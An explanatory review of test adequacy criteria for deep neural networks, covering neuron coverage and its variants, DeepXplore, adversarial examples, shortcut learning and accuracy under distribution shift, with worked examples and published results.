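# Test adequacy criteria for deep neural networks under distribution shift: neuron coverage, its limits and its use for detecting adversarial inputs

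## What it means to test a neural network enough

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests has exercised a system enough. Software engineers have used such rules for decades, mostly by counting which parts of a program their tests run. For deep neural networks, the idea dates from 2017, when researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that had followed this line of work by April 2025.

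The data a neural network meets after deployment may differ from the examples it learned from, which researchers call distribution shift. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that bundles many adequacy criteria, starts from the point that good performance on a test dataset does not guarantee accuracy on novel inputs. Testers therefore have to judge the test dataset as well as the network. Labelling images correctly also costs more than collecting them, so a tester with a large pool of unlabelled images wants to know which few are worth labelling.

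### How a network turns an image into a label

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. Layers of neurons compute these scores from the pixels. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

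*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs, with all biases set to zero. For the input (0, 1), the first value contributes nothing, and the weights on the second are 1, −2 and 1. The first hidden layer therefore has the sums 1, −2 and 1, which become the activations 1, 0 and 1 because negative sums are set to 0. The next layer's weights turn these into the sums 3, −2 and 8, which become the activations 3, 0 and 8. The output layer combines these into two scores, and the larger score decides the label. The list 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 8 is the activation trace of this input, and most adequacy criteria for networks summarise such traces over many inputs.

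Training starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a cost function, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. In a trained image network, the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to larger parts such as noses or wheels. Most image networks use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of values called a feature map. Testing tools often count the entire map as one neuron, which keeps the neuron counts in this literature low.

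### What accuracy on held-out data leaves open

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to split a labelled collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, the test set. This gives a good estimate of accuracy on new data from the same source. If a network classifies 99% of 10,000 test images correctly, its accuracy on new images from that source is very likely within about 0.2 percentage points of 99%.

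A random split makes the estimate trustworthy but also limits it, because the test set contains the same kinds of image as the training set, in the same proportions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced neuron coverage, gives the example of a network that separates faces from cars. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to red, and the network labels an image as a car whenever both are strongly activated. It would then mistake a red-nosed clown for a car, but a random test set will almost never expose the mistake because hardly any of its photographs show a clown.

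Errors of this sort can be very common just outside the test distribution. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to read handwritten digits. Networks of this type misread about 1% of ordinary digits. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range between blank paper and full ink, choosing for each pixel the direction that increased the network's error. The network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change is visible, but people still read the digits easily, since the original pixels are close to either "ink" or "no ink".

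Such images are adversarial inputs, which somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the altered image must lie within a set distance of an original that the network classified correctly, a human must still give it the original label, and the network must give it a different one. Experiments usually use the distance limit in place of human judgment.

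### What coverage does for ordinary software

Since nobody can try every input, software engineers ask how much of the program their tests have reached. Consider a function that splits a bill:

```
def share(total, people):
    divisor = 0
    if people > 0:
        divisor = people
    return total / divisor
```

The single test `share(10, 2)` runs all five lines and returns the correct answer, 5. Statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test runs, is already 100%. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every decision to go each way at least once. The `if` condition has only been true so far, so branch coverage is 50%. To raise it, the tester has to add a test like `share(10, 0)`. Statement coverage did not require this test, which crashes the program by dividing by zero.

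Huang and colleagues define coverage as the number of targets the tests reach divided by the total number of targets, which a criterion fixes in advance and which may be statements or branches, for example. Full coverage shows that no target went untested, but it does not prove a program correct, because a line can run properly on the tested values and fail on others. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) note in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls for statement coverage at its lowest integrity level. The highest level calls for a much stricter criterion, under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

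### Why the same count fails on a network

Pei and colleagues measured line coverage in the code of fifteen neural networks, with tasks ranging from digit recognition to malware detection. Ten randomly picked test inputs were enough to run every line of code for each network, and for most networks one input was enough. Neuron coverage on the same ten inputs, with the threshold at 0.75, was below 34% for every network.

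A neural network's code is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and clippings, and every image passes through all of it. The network handles an image of a 3 differently from an image of an 8 because of its weights and activations, which line coverage does not measure.

At the other extreme, it is infeasible to require tests to produce every combination of ReLU outcomes. Each ReLU acts like a branch, since its sum is either positive or not, so a network with only 100 such neurons has up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>, far more than any test set could cover. A useful criterion for networks has to set targets somewhere between trivial and infeasible, and there is no specification to determine where.

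Some researchers who build these criteria also criticize the analogy with software. In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) consider it inaccurate to equate neurons with statements and layers with execution paths. Their objection is reasonable. A programmer writes each statement for a purpose, which goes untested if the statement is never executed, but nobody assigns a purpose to a neuron, so we need evidence that leaving one inactive matters.

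### What a coverage criterion should satisfy

Whatever the targets are, software engineers expect a coverage score to behave in certain ways. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out three properties:

- **More tests never lower the score.** If test set *Y* contains everything in test set *X*, then coverage of *Y* is at least coverage of *X*. A new test cannot undo what earlier tests reached.
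- **Order does not matter.** The same tests give the same score in any sequence.
- **The score has a known maximum.** Without one, a tester cannot express the result as a percentage or tell from it when to stop.

Any score that counts reached targets and divides by a fixed total has all three. In the bill-splitting example, branch coverage goes from 50% to 100% whichever test comes first. An average, by contrast, can fall when a test is added. Accuracy drops when somebody adds a hard image to the test set, and a score based on how widely activations spread around their mean can drop with an ordinary one. Kim and colleagues accept that an unbounded score may still be useful for steering a program that generates tests, but they object to using it to measure how complete the testing is.

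These properties may be necessary, but they are not sufficient. Line coverage of a network's code has all of them and is still worthless, because it usually reaches its maximum on the first image. A known maximum may also be unreachable in practice, if some targets require behavior that no realistic input can produce. Only experiments can show whether a criterion is related to finding errors.

### The usual images, networks and attacks

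Most of those experiments use a few small image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN has colour photographs of house numbers at 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has colour images of the same size in ten classes. Of the 89 papers in the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 use MNIST, 48 use CIFAR-10 and 16 use SVHN.

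The networks are also small. Pei and colleagues tested three versions of LeNet, a family of early convolutional networks, and counted 52 neurons in LeNet-1, 148 in LeNet-4 and 268 in LeNet-5. ResNet18 is a more modern design with 18 layers. On SVHN, Missaoui and colleagues report 84.5% accuracy for LeNet-5 and 95.8% for ResNet18. LeNet appears in 50 of the surveyed papers and some version of ResNet in 41. The findings in this literature therefore mainly concern small image classifiers, and applying them to much larger networks requires further argument.

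Researchers mostly use five standard attacks to produce adversarial inputs. All five use the network's gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the network's error.

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the error.
- **BIM**, the basic iterative method from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the pixels each time so that the total change stays within a limit.
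- **MIM**, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), adds to each step of BIM a running total of the earlier directions, which steadies the search.
- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, is in its usual form BIM from a random starting point near the original image.
- **CW**, the attack of Carlini and Wagner in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It takes more computation than FGSM and tends to produce much fainter changes.

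### Scoring a test set and scoring an input

Some researchers want to measure how good a test set is, so they add adversarial inputs to it and check whether their criterion's score changes. Others try to detect whether a single input is adversarial, so that a running system can reject it. Guo and colleagues list nine papers that add error-revealing inputs to a test set and measure the coverage, and two that use coverage information to flag individual adversarial inputs.

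Researchers often blur the difference between raising a test set's coverage and detecting adversarial inputs. Missaoui and colleagues, for example, add adversarial images to a test set and record how far its coverage rises, and their abstract describes the outcome as an improvement in "detecting adversarial attacks". But adding images can never lower a coverage score, so new images of any kind tend to raise it. Suppose a criterion has ten targets and a test set reaches eight. An adversarial image that reaches a ninth lifts coverage from 80% to 90%, but so would a harmless digit in odd handwriting that reached the same target. Another adversarial image might reach only targets already covered, leaving the score unchanged even though the network gets the image wrong. At a minimum, the experimenter should add an equal number of fresh clean images to a second copy of the test set and compare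 the two rises. Even a clear difference would not identify which images were altered.

The reverse inference also fails. A perfect detector of adversarial images would not reveal that a self-driving car's test set contains no pictures taken in fog.

A separate metric, ROC-AUC, measures how well a detector distinguishes individual adversarial inputs from clean ones. The detector gives each input a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and the operator raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the share of clean inputs that trigger an alarm, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen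 clean one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an adversarial and a clean image (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A result well below 50% means that the score carries information but in the wrong direction, because clean inputs tend to score higher than adversarial ones.

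The measure covers all thresholds and ignores how rare attacks are, so a high value can make a detector look better than it is. For example, if one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of adversarial inputs at a threshold where 5% of clean inputs also trigger an alarm, then out of 100,000 inputs it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms. About 98% of its alarms are wrong.

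## Why small changes in the data make networks fail

Distribution shift can be a natural shift, a synthetic corruption or an adversarial change. A network that performs well under one of these may still fail under another.

### Natural, synthetic and adversarial change

Natural shift arises when data come from a new place, time or device, such as a hospital with a different scanner, without anyone altering the images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with such shifts, distinguishes two situations. In the first, the test data come from sources that were absent from training. In the second, the sources are familiar but their proportions change, so a group that was rare in training may matter much more in use.

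In synthetic corruption, a program adds noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images. This takes little effort, the experimenter can set the severity, and the original labels still apply. An adversarial change is also artificial, but the attacker tailors it to a network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over a set of corruptions chosen without regard to that network, and adversarial robustness as its worst-case accuracy under changes within a size limit.

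Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LeNet-5 on all three in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. Half of each shifted test set consisted of ordinary MNIST images, so the measured drops in accuracy are smaller than the drops on the changed images alone. The last column estimates accuracy on the changed half, assuming the network still got 98.68% of the ordinary half right.

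| Test set | Accuracy | Estimate for the changed half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | 98.68% | – |
| Half corrupted images | 92.07% | 85% |
| Half images from EMNIST, another handwriting collection | 92.76% | 87% |
| Half adversarial images (FGSM, BIM and PGD) | 50.06% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues also changed the mix of digits, so that about a third of the images were zeros. This is label shift, in which the images of each class look the same as before but the classes occur in different proportions. Accuracy was 98.97%, slightly above the original.

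Robustness to artificial changes is weak evidence of robustness to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks withstood image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and in which a method that improved performance on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Yet most of the evidence on choosing tests under shift comes from artificial changes. Of the 26 papers on selecting test inputs that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, eleven used adversarial inputs, eight used corrupted ones and only two used natural shift.

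### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial inputs as the effect of many small changes adding up. Suppose a neuron reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and its weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.05. An attacker raises each pixel by 0.1 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.1 where the weight is negative. Each change increases the neuron's weighted sum, before the activation function, by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on average, so the sum rises by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92.

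In general the sum moves by *εmn*, where *ε* is the change per pixel, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of pixels. If *m* stays the same, an attacker can move the sum ten times as far in an image with ten times as many pixels, without changing any pixel by more than *ε*.

Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of the contributions cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical change in the sum (its standard deviation) is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The attacker's change is 28 times larger. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388. A network can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel by no more than the noise does.

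The explanation is exact for a purely linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that deep networks behave similarly because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Their evidence is that FGSM made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87% of its test images, even though it takes only a single step and treats the network as linear around each image.

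Deep networks are not that linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network switches from one linear piece to another significantly more often when an image changes in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. The adding-up effect is real, but it cannot fully explain why small changes make deep networks fail.

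The arithmetic also assumes fixed weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on FGSM images as well as ordinary ones, its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images instead left that error at 86% or more. The same kind of network can therefore learn weights that make it much more resistant to FGSM images, which raises the question of why ordinary training does not find them.

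### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights that make a network vulnerable to small changes also help it with its task. They define a feature as a function *f* that maps an image *x* to a number and has an average of zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within a set limit, to make *y*·*f*(*x*) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust ones.

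To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas et al. (2019) altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

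The new network scored 63.3% when the wrong class was chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned only from what people can see would get almost everything wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

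If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues built training images that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker results. Their classifier's accuracy was 42.2% against changes of up to 3/255 of the pixel range, compared with 3.7% after training on normal images. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

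Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial inputs that hardly use non-robust features, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights, reasoning that all copies learn the patterns in the data but each has its own quirks. They then measured how much an attack changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. Among successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, about 40% scored below 0.1 when the perturbation limit was 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Non-robust features seem to explain nearly all of the stronger attacks, while many of the faintest exploit flaws in one set of weights.

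Researchers still dispute whether these patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test: if the patterns are as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This objection concerns how general the patterns are and does not affect the relabelling result.

### Shortcuts

Some features fail when the data come from a different source, even without an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data.

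"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear in any corner. It had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Nothing in the training data showed that this was a mistake, because position predicted the label as well as shape did.

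The network in this example was fully connected, so each neuron had a separate weight for every input. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it could not have taken this shortcut. Convolutional networks take other shortcuts, such as relying on texture, which they often do, and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. Larger datasets do not reliably remove such cues. If most photographs of cows show grass, a million more from the same source will also mostly show grass.

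### How far accuracy fell

The best-known measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and concern networks that newer models have since overtaken.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about the mildest natural shift possible. They rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Using the same image sources and labelling instructions, they collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

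Chance cannot explain drops this large, since sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The results also count against the idea that the drops came from years of tuning models on the same test images. If they had, the newest models, which had the most tuning, should have gained little on fresh images, but they gained more than older ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet set, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. Details of how people filter a dataset can evidently change accuracy by ten points.

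Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9%, which is 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%, but its mean corruption error is 76.7%, only 23% lower. The improvement also varied by corruption, with ResNet-50's ratio at 57% for brightness changes and 89% for frosted-glass blur. ResNet-50 did not lose less accuracy than AlexNet when the images were corrupted.

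Koh and colleagues report larger natural shifts. Four of their ten datasets involve photographs or scans of these kinds:

| Task | What changes | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | Location and time | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
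| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Macro F1 combines missed and false identifications and gives every species equal weight.

A drop like this can overstate the effect of the shift if the new images are simply harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder for any network to pick out. For the wheat and satellite images, Koh and colleagues trained a comparison network on a mixture that included the new source, then evaluated both networks on data from that source. The remaining gap between them came from the shift itself. The tumour and camera figures lack this control, but the camera comparison is fairly safe because the training cameras were chosen at random.

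They also picked datasets that showed large drops in performance and left out others that did not, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations. Their results show that natural shift can cause large drops, but not how often it does.

### Where current vision models stand

Recent models, which learn from far larger image collections, do much better on some of these shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a family of such models and compares them on three test sets. Between the smallest model and the 840-million-parameter model, the score rises from 87.0% to 90.3% on ImageNet-ReaL, the ordinary validation set with improved labels; from 60.4% to 90.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions; and from 50.9% to 78.6% on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

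The larger model has almost closed the gap for renditions, though the levels are only roughly comparable because the sets cover different numbers of classes. Part of the improvement may also come from the training data. A model trained on millions of web images has probably been trained on many cartoons, so cartoons are no longer much of a shift for it.

Physical changes still make classifiers fail. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print, under 216 conditions. They grouped the conditions by the classifiers' average accuracy, and even the "mild" group needed an average of only 40%. In the "extreme" group, the classifiers averaged less than 20%.

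### Predicting accuracy on shifted data

For mild shifts, accuracy on the original test set is an excellent guide to accuracy on the new one. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their models well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A CIFAR-10 model with 90% accuracy on the original images should get about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% should get about 88%. The ranking of models barely changed. But the size of the drop can't be worked out from the original test set, because measuring it requires labelled images from the new source.

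Accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on shifted data less well as the shift grows. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between models' accuracy on ImageNet and on the set that Recht and colleagues collected, but about 0.6 for renditions, sketches and a set of deliberately difficult photographs. *DINOv3* compares mid-sized models from two earlier families, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Their scores are close on ImageNet-ReaL (89.0% and 89.3%) but differ by almost 10 points on ObjectNet (57.3% and 66.9%).

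Other methods estimate accuracy from a network's outputs on unlabelled images from the new source. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, shows that they fail when the training data contain a strong spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass. This matters because testers would want to be warned of such shortcuts. On groups without such a correlation, four of the five methods tested ranked accuracies reasonably well.

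Even a correct prediction of overall accuracy can hide how many of the network's answers have changed. Wei and colleagues point out that the fall in accuracy equals the share of images whose answers become wrong minus the share whose answers become right. If 10% become wrong and 8% become right, accuracy falls by two points, although the network has changed its answer on at least 18% of the images.

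They also tried to predict which images would fail. They took images that each classifier got right, applied synthetic corruptions, and ranked the images by the average probability that the classifier still gave to the correct class. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image instead put 58% and 36% of the failures in the riskiest fifth. Performance under synthetic corruption therefore helps predict real failures, even though good performance guarantees little.

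### What this means for choosing tests

A test set drawn from the training source cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout that source. In the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues note that at least three rules give the right answers: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. More test images of the same kind would not distinguish between these rules.

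The direct remedy is to collect data that break the correlation, such as images with stars and moons in every corner. This works well when the tester suspects the right shortcut, but few people would think to check for a metal token on an X-ray. Testers also can't get labelled data from every future hospital or camera.

Internal units are worth examining because they can reveal differences between networks that give the same labels. A network that relies on position and one that relies on shape may label every test image identically, but they compute those labels differently, so their activations can differ. Missaoui and colleagues build on this idea by focusing on neurons whose behaviour carries over to new data. At the least, a tester can find out that no test image has strongly activated a certain neuron, without guessing beforehand what kind of image would.

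## Counting active neurons and activation ranges

The simplest way to measure a network's internal activity is to count the neurons that the tests activate. Pei and colleagues built their testing tool, DeepXplore, around this count. Later criteria measure finer details, such as ranges of activation, the effect of one neuron on another, or paths through several layers.

### Neuron coverage

For a test set *T*, a network with a set of neurons *N*, and a threshold *t*:

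neuron coverage = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

Here out(*n*, *x*) is the activation of neuron *n* for input *x*. The paper's formula has "for all" inputs, but its text and experiments use "at least one". In an example with eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five of them above a threshold of 0, so its neuron coverage is 5/8.

A single threshold makes little sense if activations run from 0 to 1 in one layer and from 0 to 50 in another. For such networks, Pei and colleagues first scale the activations within each layer:

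scaled activation = (activation − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

Min-max scaling here uses the minimum and maximum activations among the neurons of one layer for one input. The most active neuron in the layer therefore always gets 1 and the least active gets 0, even if all the activations were small before scaling. At a threshold just below 1, only the most active neuron in each layer would count as active.

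With the threshold at 0.75, the 10,000 images in the full MNIST test set cover 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. No image activates the remaining 22, 35 and 44 neurons above the threshold. By contrast, the test set for three detectors of malicious PDF files covers 100% of their neurons.

One of Pei and colleagues' two arguments that neuron coverage is meaningful is a comparison with line coverage. Ten random inputs reached 100% line coverage, while neuron coverage stayed low (no more than 1.5% in the ImageNet networks). This is weak support, because any measure that needs more than ten images to reach 100% would also have come out below line coverage.

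The other argument is that different kinds of image activate different neurons. On average, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons in LeNet-5, two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. If each image activated 84 neurons at random, two images would share only about 26, so even images of different digits activate many of the same neurons. The experiment shows that a test set with more classes will tend to have higher neuron coverage, but not that the extra neurons have anything to do with mistakes.

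### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore also creates new images, with two aims: to make networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task. If they give different answers to the same image, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The procedure is:

1. Take an unlabelled seed image that all the networks put in the same class, *c*.
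2. Pick one network, *j*, at random. The aim is to make this network change its answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Pick a neuron, *n*, that no test has activated so far.
4. Compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective below.
5. Adjust these changes so that the image stays realistic, then move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the networks disagree. Save the image, update the record of activated neurons, and go on to the next seed, stopping once coverage reaches the desired level.

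The objective is:

Σ<sub>*k*≠*j*</sub> *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] − *λ*<sub>1</sub> · *F<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] + *λ*<sub>2</sub> · *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*)

*F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, the original answer, and *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen neuron. The sum rises when the other networks give *c* a higher probability, and the second term rises when network *j* gives it a lower one. *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the balance between the aims. Gradient ascent changes the image while the networks' weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of what happens in training.

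Without constraints, the procedure would produce noise patterns that no camera could record. Pei and colleagues therefore allow DeepXplore to make three kinds of change to an image: brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount, changing only the pixels inside one rectangle (as if something blocked part of the lens), or adding several tiny dark patches that resemble dirt. Most of their experiments on images use only the brightness change. In one example, a network for self-driving cars correctly steers left at a bend, but steers right into the guardrail when the picture is slightly darker.

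From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of the three MNIST networks and at least 1,969 for each of the three ImageNet networks. It can't find a mistake that all the networks make, and it is less effective when they are nearly identical. When the training sets of two copies of LeNet-1 differed by one image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the copies differed by one filter per convolutional layer, it needed about 70 steps.

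Most of this success could come from searching for disagreement, with neuron coverage adding little. To check, Pei and colleagues ran the generator on MNIST three times with the coverage term and three times without it:

| Run | Coverage without → with the term | Average pixel distance from the seed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
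| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by at least a tenth. Pei and colleagues count this as a success because the images moved further from their seeds, which they treat as diversity. But these runs allowed only brightness changes, so a larger distance mostly means a brighter or darker picture and is a poor measure of whether the images expose different kinds of error.

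Pei and colleagues added 100 of the generated images to the MNIST training set, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. They tested the generator as a whole, so we can't tell from this result how much neuron coverage contributed.

### Ranges of activation

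*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) makes two objections to neuron coverage as DeepXplore computes it. The first is that neurons differ greatly in their typical activations, so one threshold can't suit them all. A neuron whose activations are always small may not exceed the threshold on any test input. The second is that activations are scaled within each layer, using a minimum and maximum that change from image to image. A scaled activation of 0.3 can therefore represent a strong response to one image and a faint response to another.

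Their remedy is to compare each neuron with its own record. They run the whole training set through the network and note the lowest and highest activation of each neuron *n*, low<sub>*n*</sub> and high<sub>*n*</sub>. They call the range between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Their criteria are:

- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

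  Σ<sub>*n*</sub> (number of sections of *n* reached) / (*k* · |*N*|)

- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts activations outside the training range. If *U* is the number of neurons that some test pushes above high<sub>*n*</sub>, and *L* is the number that some test pushes below low<sub>*n*</sub>, the score is:

  (*U* + *L*) / (2 · |*N*|)

- **Strong neuron activation coverage** uses only the upper side:

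  *U* / |*N*|

- **Top-k neuron coverage** ignores the training range. It counts the neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test:

  |{*n* ∈ *N* : *n* ∈ top<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

Ma and colleagues also count top-k neuron patterns. An image's pattern consists of the *k* neurons it activates most in each layer. The score is the number of different patterns in the test set, rather than a percentage like the other scores.

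The ordinary MNIST test set gives these results:

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 64.5% | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| k-multisection, *k* = 10,000 | 37.3% | 39.7% | 37.2% |
| Neuron boundary | 43.3% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Strong neuron activation | 38.5% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Top-1 neuron | 61.5% | 62.2% | 49.3% |
| Top-3 neuron | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.4% |

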